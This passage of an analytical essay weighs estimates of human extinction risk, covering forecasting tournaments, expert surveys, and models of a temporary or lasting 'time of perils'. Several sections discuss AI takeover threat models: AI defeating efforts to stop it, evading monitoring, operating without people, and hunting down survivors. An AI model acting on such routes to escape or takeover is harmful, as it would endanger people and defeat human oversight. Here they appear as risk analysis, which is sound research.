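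The Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on any of the long-term risks, so these results give little reason to trust the experts' 6% more. But if danger grows with AI capability, people who expected slow progress probably put the risk too low, given how fast AI has actually advanced.

A newer panel allows a rough check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts in May and June 2026 on the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, their median estimate is 2% by 2100. If by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median is 10%, and 15% for a catastrophe of that size from any cause. None of these is an extinction forecast. In the 2022 tournament,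 superforecasters' median chance of extinction was about a ninth of their median chance of catastrophe, and experts' was about three-tenths. If those proportions still hold, 15% would imply an extinction risk of roughly 2 to 5%.

### Newer forecasts of extinction

Forecasts since then have mostly risen, though they come from different people answering different questions. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave a mean chance of 5% to extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points.

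Some people inside the AI companies are far more worried. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his estimate and two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50%, without giving a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

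| Forecast | Chance | As a constant yearly rate | Multiple of the 1 in 14,000 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% by 2100 | 1 in 7,800 | 1.8 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 6% by 2100 | 1 in 1,300 | 11 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 (includes near-extinction) | 5% by 2100 | 1 in 1,450 | 10 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% in ten years | over 1 in 95 | over 150 |

Hubinger's estimate in the last row is for one particular decade and can't be extrapolated to later ones, because the danger from AI may come only once.

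Other widely quoted figures for AI cover more than extinction. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the question. A December 2024 survey, cited in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, also combined extinction with extreme disempowerment. A quarter of its respondents put the chance at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more.

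*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, reports a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 among 59 people who attended a meeting of AI safety leaders. One of them put extinction alone below 10%, and another thought it "fairly hard". In the discussion that followed, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that a takeover would lead to extinction within the following 300 years about a quarter of the time. Together, these guesses from people who think a takeover is quite likely imply about a 9% chance of extinction following a takeover in the next ten years.

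Outside the AI field, a Lancet commission on threats to health over the next 75 years concluded in October 2026 that nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, particularly to make biological weapons, could cause human extinction. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that the commission considered the probability low.

### Killing everyone

Many sceptics accept that a modern catastrophe could kill billions but doubt that it could kill everyone. To bring eight billion people below the tournament's threshold of 5,000, it would have to kill more than 99.9999% of them. People live on every continent and on remote islands, under very different conditions, and survivors would try to adapt.

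ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews the hazards individually and finds that most fall short of causing extinction. In one model of a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, more than five billion people die, mostly from famine, and nearly three billion survive. Another research team expects much less soot and a milder outcome. European diseases may have killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, but some people survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could end the species. He also cites Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who judge extinction from a biological weapon extremely unlikely, though not impossible. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers extinction "a very high bar" even for several of these threats combined.

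Even if much of this is right, the rate could still have risen. The Cuban Missile Crisis calculation already assumes that 999 nuclear wars out of 1,000 leave survivors. Ord's threshold for a raised rate is only 0.01% per century, so reasonably likely catastrophes would meet it even if they had a very small chance of killing everyone. A nuclear war with a 10% chance of happening this century would reach the threshold if one such war in 1,000 killed everyone.

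Some newer hazards may also threaten people in remote places. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all existing life. They feared that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and so threaten both people and their food supply. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that a pandemic might never reach isolated groups, whereas a hostile AI could go looking for them. That would help explain why the superforecasters gave AI a much higher extinction risk than pathogens, but it assumes that the AI would have both a reason to hunt down the last survivors and the physical means to do so.

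*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out what an argument that AI could cause human extinction has to establish. A dangerous AI process must have serious effects in the real world, and those effects must spread widely. Attempts to stop them must fail, the damage must grow into a catastrophe for civilisation, and the remaining people must then fail to survive or recover. Each step needs its own evidence, and proof that an AI can do brilliant research or attack computer networks does not establish the later steps. If there were six independent steps, each with an even chance of happening, the probability of all six would be 1 in 64.

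But the steps may not be independent. An AI capable enough to defeat the first attempts to stop it would probably have a better chance of defeating later ones, so the chance of the full chain could be much closer to that of its least likely step. There are also several routes to disaster, including misuse by people and reckless competition between companies, and each adds to the total risk. Sienicki and Sienicki recognise these complications and give no probability of extinction. Their analysis is a good reason to distrust any argument that jumps from powerful AI to human extinction, but it does not show that the risk is small.

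### Are the estimates inflated?

A second objection is that, even if extinction is possible, estimates of its probability are unreliable. Superforecasters earned the title on questions that resolved within about two years, and *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points to an analysis in which Metaculus predictions become less accurate as the period gets longer. Nobody has ever scored an extinction forecast. But this uncertainty applies to low estimates as much as high ones. Someone who is sure that the risk is under 0.01% per century has no better record on extinction than someone who says 6%, and needs a reason for being so confident.

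The choice of respondents can bias estimates. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement has made extinction risk one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in such risks. The AI safety leaders were at a meeting about existential risk, which people who think the danger is small had little reason to attend. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes Thorstad's argument that Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. But selection can hardly explain the superforecasters' estimate of 1%, which is enough by itself to imply a large rise in the rate.

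The way researchers ask the question may distort the answers much more. When the Institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. Percentages may steer people towards numbers between 1 and 99, even when they mean "possible but extremely unlikely". In a reply to readers, an Institute employee thought that the tournament's participants were less susceptible, since most experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If asking for odds cut the superforecasters' 1% by a factor of 1,000, their rate would be 1 in 7.8 million a year, well below Ord's natural estimate, and most of that group's evidence for a rise would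 disappear.

The answers also varied widely, which suggests that many participants were guessing and that the median is less precise than it may look. Even without seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%.

Criticism of the AI researcher survey has been less pointed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who think that talk of speculative disasters distracts from the harm AI already does, which may be true whatever the risk of extinction is. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replied in October 2025 that people underestimate how robust its methods are, partly because an earlier write-up was too brief. However good its methods were, the survey combined extinction with disempowerment, so its results can't show the risk of extinction alone.

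The missile crisis, the expert forecasts and the superforecasters' lower forecasts all suggest that human activity has raised the risk of extinction. A rise is likely, because all three would have to overstate the risk greatly for the true rate to be no higher than the natural one. The size of the rise is much less certain, since anything from ten times to several thousand times the natural rate would fit current evidence.

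### What would settle the matter

Evidence about the steps that would lead to extinction could narrow that range. Nuclear winter models differ on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, which researchers could measure. They could also study how well isolated communities could feed themselves if trade stopped. For AI, they could test whether systems can evade monitoring, keep operating without human help, and run the factories and power stations they would need once people were gone. A clear failure at any essential step would lower the estimated risk from that route.

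A cheaper option would be to improve the surveys, which could ask the same experts for both odds and percentages, and ask about extinction and disempowerment separately. The Institute is working on methods for forecasting very low probabilities. In 2030 it will also score more of its tournament questions, including whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

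Near-term events may not show which camp is right, however, because the tournament's most and least worried participants made surprisingly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators, even though they differed widely on extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute followed up in 2023 by bringing together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find the sources of their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Even the sceptics' figure is about 1 in 65,000 a year, some 15 times Ord's estimate for all natural causes. If only a tenth of that were extinction, AI would still raise the total risk of extinction to more than double the natural rate.

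## The view that the danger is temporary

Many people who think that human activity has raised the risk of human extinction also expect the risk to fall again. In their view, humanity gained the power to destroy itself before learning to handle that power, and the danger will pass once humanity learns to do so. Not all of them say that humanity will survive that long, and the dangerous period would also be temporary if it ended in extinction.

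### Sagan, Parfit and Ord

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the hypothesis its name in his book *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined that on many planets, life might evolve and produce an intelligent species that discovers science and can soon save and take lives on a vast scale. Some civilisations limit what their members may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan gave no odds, but he thought the danger came from gaining power faster than wisdom. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* quotes his warning that people would surely destroy themselves if they kept gaining only power.

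The philosopher Derek Parfit came to a similar view. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) collects his statements. In 1984 Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history" and said that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period. In 2015 he told an audience in Oxford that this might be the critical period in the history of the universe, if it contains no other intelligent beings.

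MacAskill notes that Parfit never argued for the claim in print. In the 2015 talk, Parfit did give one reason, that people will be safer once they have spread to other planets, because a very large asteroid could then no longer kill everyone. That might explain why the extinction rate would fall in future, but not why it would be higher now than 10,000 years ago, when people were just as exposed to asteroids. Parfit even said that nuclear war was probably not one of the ways human history might end.

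Later versions of this view emphasize technology again. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) wrote that accelerating technological progress might be bringing humankind to "a critical phase in its career", and he named machine intelligence and nanotechnology as well as nuclear war. Ord opens the first chapter of *The Precipice* with Sagan's passage. He puts the chance of extinction or unrecoverable collapse during the twentieth century at about 1 in 100, and the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6. He expects the risk to keep rising each century if humanity's power keeps outgrowing its wisdom.

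MacAskill doubts that the present is the most influential time in history, but he measures influence by how much good a given amount of money or effort can do. He could be right even if the risk of human extinction is now at its peak, because a time can be dangerous without people being able to do much about the danger.

### Two ways for the period to end

Ord argues that the present level of risk is unsustainable, so within a few centuries people will either bring it down or destroy themselves.

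His estimate implies that the dangerous period will be short, but it would be short even if humanity never became safer. At his rate of about 0.18 per century, humanity would then last 5.5 centuries on average, and the period would end in extinction. The period's shortness is therefore not evidence about whether humanity will survive it.

To work out those odds, we also need to know how quickly an escape is likely to come. Suppose that catastrophe strikes at a constant rate $\delta$ and that humanity reaches lasting safety at a constant rate $\varepsilon$, both per century. The period ends as soon as either happens, so the rates add:

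$$\text{average length} = \frac{1}{\delta+\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{chance of escape} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta+\varepsilon}$$

With Ord's 0.18 for catastrophe and 0.2 for escape, the period lasts 2.6 centuries on average and ends in escape 52% of the time. Other escape rates give very different odds:

| Escape rate per century | Average wait for escape if no catastrophe came first | Average length of the period | Chance that it ends in escape |
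|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 0.8 centuries | 85% |
| 0.2 | 500 years | 2.6 centuries | 52% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 years | 3.5 centuries | 35% |
| 0.05 | 2,000 years | 4.3 centuries | 22% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 years | 5.2 centuries | 5% |

Cutting the escape rate from 0.2 to 0.01 only doubles the length of the dangerous period, but it makes escape ten times less likely. Because extinction would also end the period, two people could agree that the danger will be over by 2600 and disagree completely about whether humanity will have survived.

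Survivors could not infer their odds of survival from how long the period lasted, either. If the rates of extinction and escape are constant, the average length of the period is the same whichever way it ends. In the bottom row, the 5% who escape do so after about 520 years on average. Escape would take an average of 10,000 years without the risk of extinction, but nearly everyone who needed longer died first. Ord expects future historians to name our period. They would find that it had been short even if humanity had been unlikely to survive it.

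Ord does think that humanity will probably make it, but his separate reason is that people cause these risks and so can address them. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a better-than-even chance of escape only if the average wait for it were less than 550 years. A 90% chance would require an average wait of only about 60 years. If the risk kept rising, as Ord expects it to without serious effort, escape would have to come sooner still. People's ability to address the risks makes escape possible, but it is little guide to how soon escape is likely.

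The calculation also treats all of Ord's risk as recurring. Humanity might instead face his 10% AI risk once, at the start, and then only the remaining 7.4% per century. With the same escape rate of 0.2, its chance of surviving the dangerous period would rise from 52% to about 65%. But the claim that the period must be short would be weaker, because a humanity that survived the arrival of AI and then never became safer would last 13 centuries on average instead of 5.5.

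### Reasons to expect a fall

The escape rate of 0.2 is only an assumption, so anyone who expects humanity to survive needs reasons to think the rate will fall.

One reason to think the danger is temporary is that some of it comes from transition risks, which exist while a technology is new and people have not yet built defences or agreed on rules. If the number of dangerous inventions still to come is limited, these risks will eventually end. Three more transitions with a 10% risk of extinction each would leave a 73% chance of surviving all three.

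Nobody knows how many such inventions remain. Ten more, each with a 10% risk of extinction, would leave a 35% chance of surviving them all. The argument also does not cover state risks, such as the risk from nuclear arsenals. Engineered pathogens could pose another, since the knowledge of how to make them would outlast the first dangerous decades.

Another reason to think the danger is temporary is that sudden jumps in risk seem rarely to last in other cases. Someone with a severe infection or a gunshot wound may face a high risk of dying for a week or two, and then either dies or gets better. It is hard to think of people who face a one-in-four chance of death again and again over a long period, and even soldiers in the worst battles rarely do. So perhaps we shouldn't expect constant high risk for humanity either.

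I don't put much weight on this comparison, though the pattern is real. Long stretches of high risk are rare partly because the people exposed to them die, which is no reassurance about humanity's chances of survival. Patients often recover because the body heals itself, and a world with bioweapons has no obvious equivalent. Ageing is also a large exception to the pattern, since a person's yearly risk of dying climbs for decades and never returns to its level in youth.

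A related argument is that the extinction rate was low for 200,000 years, as humanity's survival record shows, so if it is high now, it must have risen very recently. Anyone who accepts one huge change in the rate should accept that a second is possible. But one could equally expect the new level to last, because huge changes are rare, with only one in 200,000 years. Patterns like these are not enough to predict a risk that depends on particular technologies.

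Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long worked on existential risk, offers something more specific. In a comment from September 2022, quoted in EA Forum's *Time of perils*, he predicted that if civilisation survives, the rate will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. Shulman lists seven developments that could bring this about:

- wealth and technology that protect people from every kind of natural disaster
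- cheap and widespread detection of pathogens, with barriers and sterilisation to stop them
- technology that lets neutral countries live through a nuclear winter
- local production with short supply chains, which can regrow after a disruption
- settlements in space, beyond the reach of a local disaster
- aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the aims people intend, which could block threats from misaligned AI
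- technology that keeps policies stable, such as AI police that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years

A fall in the risk is less certain than the length of the list may suggest. The total extinction rate is roughly the sum of the rates from separate hazards, so it can't drop below the rate from the largest hazard that remains. Perfect protection against pathogens would do nothing about misaligned AI. If the only remaining danger carried a risk of 1% per century, the total would still be 1%. Protection from natural disasters can reduce the total very little, because the natural rate is already so low. A large fall therefore depends mostly on the last three items, which could in principle protect against many hazards at once, including some that nobody has thought of.

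Shulman also expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable situation. This is partly right, since unstable situations do not last, but extinction is the most stable situation of all, and the world could reach it first. Shulman thinks the chance of reaching a robustly safe state is above 50%, so in the calculation with two exits, he must think escape is likely to come before catastrophe. He adds that even a chance of about 50% would give civilisation a very long life expectancy.

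### How short and how safe

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall, but his *High risk, low reward* gives the clearest statement of what such a fall would involve. In his model, the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, each with risk *r*, and the risk per century then drops to a much lower post-peril rate, $r_l$. The chance of surviving the dangerous period is $(1-r)^N$.

Thorstad sets *r* at 20% per century, slightly above Ord's figure. At that rate, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving a dangerous period that lasts five centuries and about one chance in 70,000 of surviving one that lasts fifty. He compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving and good reason to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the chance of surviving is less than 1 in $10^{35}$, and it makes more sense to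 enjoy the time left.

Thorstad uses the model to calculate how much good it would do to reduce the risk in this century alone. He counts the benefit in centuries of human life, each worth as much as the present one. If the risk never falls, the benefit is small and, oddly, does not depend on how high the risk is. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth lowers the chance of extinction this century by two percentage points, and the future this saves would last five centuries on average, so the gain is a tenth of a century. Cutting a 1% risk by a tenth lowers the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, but the future it saves would last 100 centuries on average, so the gain is the same.

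The result changes if there is a safe period to reach. For an action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, with *v* as the value of one century, the gain is

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,V_{\text{safe}}, \qquad V_{\text{safe}} = v\,\frac{1-r_l}{r_l}$$

The left-hand term covers the dangerous centuries themselves and can never exceed *fv*. Any large gain has to come from the other term, which one can read from left to right. The action prevents a catastrophe this century with probability *fr*. Humanity must then survive the remaining *N* − 1 dangerous centuries, and only after that does it collect the value of the safe future, which is large only if $r_l$ is very small. These are some of Thorstad's results for a one-tenth cut in a 20% risk, in centuries of value:

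| | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting through | 64% | 11% | 1 in 70,000 |
| Gain if the later risk is 1% per century | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Gain if the later risk is 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Gain if the later risk is 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts only two centuries, every tenfold reduction in the later risk makes the action about ten times as valuable. If it lasts fifty, the later risk hardly matters, because humanity has almost no chance of surviving that long. And if the later risk is as high as 1%, the action gains less than two centuries even when the dangerous period is very short. So anyone who thinks that the present risk is around 20% and that reducing it is enormously valuable must believe that the danger will end soon and that the world will be extremely safe afterwards.

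People who think the present risk is lower can allow for a much longer dangerous period. At 2% per century, humanity has a 36% chance of surviving fifty dangerous centuries. If the risk later falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.8 centuries, eight times the figure in the table. For any length *N*, the term for the safe future is largest when *r* equals 1/*N*. Humanity will probably survive the dangerous period without help if the risk is much lower, and will probably go extinct in some later century anyway if it is much higher.

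### More than one dangerous period

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends this model to measures that last only a short time by working in years instead of centuries. In one example, the risk is 0.22% a year for the next 100 years, which adds up to 20% over the century, and 0.01% a year after that, until the universe ends after 10,000 years. A measure that halves the risk for just five years is worth about 28.6 years of a world like the present one, because it lowers the chance of extinction by a little over half a percentage point and the future it protects averages more than 5,000 years.

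Muñoz Morán also allows for several dangerous periods, or "great filters", with quieter times in between. The time of perils is the special case with a single filter. *How bad would human extinction be?*, Rethink Priorities' summary of the work, calls the version with several filters more general and therefore more plausible. It is easier to believe that dangerous periods may return than that the present one must be the last. But allowing for more filters makes the hypothesis less reassuring. If humanity faced ten filters with a 20% risk of extinction each, it would have only an 11% chance of passing them all.

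A single extra filter, or dangerous period, makes less difference. If every year of human life has the same value, a measure that reduces risk for five years is about 18 times as valuable in the time of perils as under constant risk. Adding a second filter lowers that value by about 18%. But it raises the value of a measure that lasts 2,000 years by about 22%, because the protection is still in place when the next dangerous period arrives.

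How fast the risk falls matters much more. Muñoz Morán also models a risk that declines exponentially towards a low level. With the default settings, a five-year measure is then worth only about 5% more than under constant risk, because most of the modelled worlds end before the risk has fallen very far. The claim that humanity is gradually becoming safer is therefore much weaker than the time of perils hypothesis, which requires the risk to drop within a few centuries.

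These results also depend on how much risk remains after the dangerous period. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, an online discussion of the model, a reader pointed out that the default is 1 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of lasting another million years is about 1 in $10^{43}$. The default is also higher than the most cautious upper bound on the natural extinction rate, 1 in 14,000 a year, so the model's safe period would be more dangerous than the Stone Age. Muñoz Morán agreed that a much smaller figure might be more realistic, but had no strong intuition about how the risk would change over the coming centuries. Shulman expects the rate to approach zero, which would make the gains from surviving the present far larger than the model's defaults imply.

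David Bernard's *Charting the precipice* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) examines a strong version of the hypothesis that the danger is temporary, in which aligned AI ends the danger and a vast and valuable future follows. Bernard lists 18 premises that this version may need. If they were all necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be about 1 in 260,000. He offers these figures only as an illustration, because the premises are related and some may not be needed, but he does think a low probability for this version is reasonable.

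That low probability applies to the whole case for treating risk reduction as overwhelmingly important, and only five of the 18 premises concern whether the extinction rate will fall. The others cover matters such as the present danger from AI, the welfare of animals, the value of digital minds and the ethics of creating future people. The five are that aligned AI will be able to deal with the other risks, that it will prevent misaligned AI, that it will stay aligned, that it will stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it, and that no unforeseen danger will get past it. If these five were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 24%. At 50% each, it would be 3%. Any way of ending the danger without AI would raise the overall chance that it ends.

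## The view that the danger will persist

Someone who doubts that the danger is temporary could mean that the extinction rate will stay high, that it may rise further, or only that nobody has given a good reason to expect it to fall. These claims need different evidence. Predicting that the rate will stay high for thousands of years is as bold as predicting that it will drop, since both depend on technology and politics that do not exist yet. The claim that it may rise needs only a believable way for that to happen. Showing that every argument for a fall is weak does not show that the rate will stay where it is.

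Thorstad argues that the case for a fall is weak. He does not predict that the danger will last.

### The argument from technology

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers people he calls pessimists, who put existential risk this century at something like 20%. They think the risk is high because humanity has built technologies with unprecedented destructive power. But future technology will probably be far more powerful than today's, and Thorstad points out that the same reasoning might suggest that later centuries will be more dangerous than this one. A pessimist who expects the risk to fall has to explain how humanity will soon learn to manage what it invents.

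Thorstad borrows the 20% figure to see what follows from it, so his argument has no force against someone who thinks the present risk is small. He considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall (growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space) and finds them inconclusive. An earlier version, Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, expressed this doubt more strongly. He does not settle in either version whether AI could end the danger, and in the published paper he sets that question aside as too large to answer there. This is a big gap, because the strongest reasons Shulman lists for expecting the risk to fall depend on AI.

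Thorstad complains that the argument about wisdom is "thin on details". Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its power, but they say little about why a dramatic increase in wisdom should come soon or how it would reduce the risk. Thorstad accepts that people may become less prejudiced and more used to thinking about global dangers, but he doubts that such familiar trends could reduce the risk by the huge factor that pessimists need. If greater care halved a risk of 20% per century, the half-life of humanity would rise from about 310 years to 660, which is still very short.

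But technological power and extinction risk have not always risen together. Between 1800 and 1940 people gained railways, electricity and aircraft, and as far as anyone knows the chance of extinction barely changed. It probably jumped afterwards because of one invention. New technology can also help defenders as much as attackers. The growth of technology in general is therefore a poor guide to future risk, which depends on which inventions are coming and who will be able to use them.

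### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, not careful policy.

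Bostrom's main example is the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought of in 1933. Luckily, building a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, so only states have managed it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have found it too, and warning them would have spread it. A government could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and metal, so sooner or later some people would have begun destroying cities.

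The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need all countries to cooperate, especially when national security is at stake. People's motives vary widely, with many acting from self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

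Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. The last column of this table applies the distinction between state risks and transition risks to them.

| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's example | How the risk runs over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Recurs while the means are widely available |
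| 2a | Powerful actors have a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Recurs while the incentive lasts |
| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Grows as the damage accumulates |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw that nobody intended | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Arises once, at discovery or first use |

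A vulnerability can appear or disappear long after the original invention. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, partly because submarines were hard to find, so neither could expect to win by striking first. If a later technology made submarines easy to track, the incentive to strike first could return even though the bombs had not changed.

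This is a believable way for the extinction rate to rise, but the argument includes no estimate of that rate. Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts global economic output by more than half for over a decade. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, but his paper is mostly about the weaker one. Suppose a devastating event happened every 200 years on average and one in 100 of them killed everyone. The extinction rate from this source would be 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below the most cautious ceiling on the natural rate, 1 in 14,000. Life in that world would be terrible, but humanity would have a 78% chance of lasting another 5,000 years.

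The hypothesis does not predict when a black ball will appear, either. The risk can rise or fall with each draw, depending on the assumptions made about the urn. If it holds 10,000 balls and exactly one is black, the chance that the next ball is black rises from 1 in 5,000 after 5,000 safe draws to 1 in 1,000 after 9,000. But if the urn is so large that it never runs low, and every possible share of black balls seemed equally likely at the start, the chance after *n* safe draws is 1/(*n* + 2), which falls with each safe draw.

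Even in the falling version, a black ball would eventually come out, just as extinction would eventually happen under Lindy's law. This version also treats all inventions as alike, but a long run of safe ploughs and telescopes is weak evidence about the safety of engineered pathogens.

Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He adds that even if it is true, civilisation would not necessarily be doomed, since better policing or global governance could protect a vulnerable world, and a vulnerability ends if people develop an affordable defence. But if no defence is possible and the technology is never lost, the vulnerability is permanent.

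### More people able to do it

For the first type of vulnerability, the number of people with destructive power matters as much as how destructive that power is. The physician John Sotos turned this idea into a simple model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) to estimate how long technological civilisations last. That lifetime is one of the unknowns in the Drake equation, a formula for the number of detectable alien civilisations.

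Suppose *E* actors are each able to end civilisation, and each has a chance *P* of doing so in any given year. The chances of doing nothing multiply across actors as well as years, so the chance that civilisation lasts *y* years is

$$S(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

When *P* is small, this is the ordinary survival equation with a constant rate of *E* × *P*, and the median lifetime is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. A thousandfold increase in the number of actors shortens it a thousandfold:

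| Capable actors | Median lifetime if each has a 1 in a million chance of acting per year | Median lifetime if each has a 1 in a billion chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69,000 years | 69 million years |
| 1,000 | 690 years | 690,000 years |
| 100,000 | 7 years | 6,900 years |
| 10 million | 25 days | 69 years |

Civilisation would probably not last a century if 10 million people were able to end it, even if each of them would typically wait hundreds of millions of years before acting. Sotos therefore worries about technology that gives this power to ordinary specialists. He used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate how many people might come to have it. From this he calculated that civilisation's median lifetime would be decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about how rarely anyone would use the power.

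However, being able to publish biomedical research does not mean being able to end civilisation. If nobody has that ability today, *E* is zero and so is the risk in the model. Sotos's result is better read as a warning about what would happen if the ability spread than as a forecast for the present world. His model also stops at the end of technological civilisation, which many people might survive. The survivors could even be safer for a while, because few would still have the necessary equipment. Bostrom notes, however, that people could remember or rediscover the dangerous knowledge as they rebuilt.

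The model assumes that *E* and *P* stay constant, that the actors decide independently, and that the first to act succeeds. Sotos also considers a growing number of actors, which makes the outlook much worse. A constant 1,000 actors with a one-in-a-million chance each give a median lifetime of about 690 years, but if their number doubles every ten years, the median falls to 56 years.

Such growth is not inevitable. By Bostrom's count, only nine states had nuclear weapons 73 years after Hiroshima, partly because of treaties, and no other group was known to have ever had them. The growth also could not continue indefinitely, because 1,000 actors doubling every decade would outnumber today's world population within about 230 years.

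Independence matters because people often act in groups. If the 1,000 actors belonged to ten groups of 100, and each group always acted as one with a one-in-a-million chance per year, there would be only ten independent actors, and the median lifetime would be 69,000 years. If the task needs several people, anyone who refuses or goes to the police can stop it. But willing people can find each other. Bostrom points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. A war or a spreading ideology could also raise the chance of action for many people at once, and a higher average *P* shortens the median lifetime in proportion.

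Sotos argues that variation in *P* shortens civilisation's life further. That is true if some actors are more dangerous than others. If two actors each have a *P* of 10%, civilisation has an 81% chance of surviving the year, whereas if one has 20% and the other zero, the chance is 80%. But if *P* is the same for everyone and we do not know what it is, the uncertainty raises the chance of survival. If it is equally likely that both actors have 20% or both have zero, the chance of surviving the year is 82%, and the advantage grows over time because one of the two possibilities carries no risk.

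The assumption that any attempt succeeds is the most doubtful, because it leaves no room for defence. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the yearly risk becomes *E* × *P* × *s*, and survival depends on whether *s* falls faster than *E* grows. For example, the risk might start at 0.1% a year and the number of actors might double every ten years. If improving defences then halve the success rate every eight years, the total risk over all future time is about 0.06, which leaves a 94% chance that civilisation never ends this way. If they halve it every 12.5 years, the risk keeps climbing and civilisation's median lifetime is about 170 years. A modest difference in how fast defences improve determines whether the danger fades or grows, so the number of capable actors is not enough to establish that the danger will persist.

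### What lasting a billion years requires

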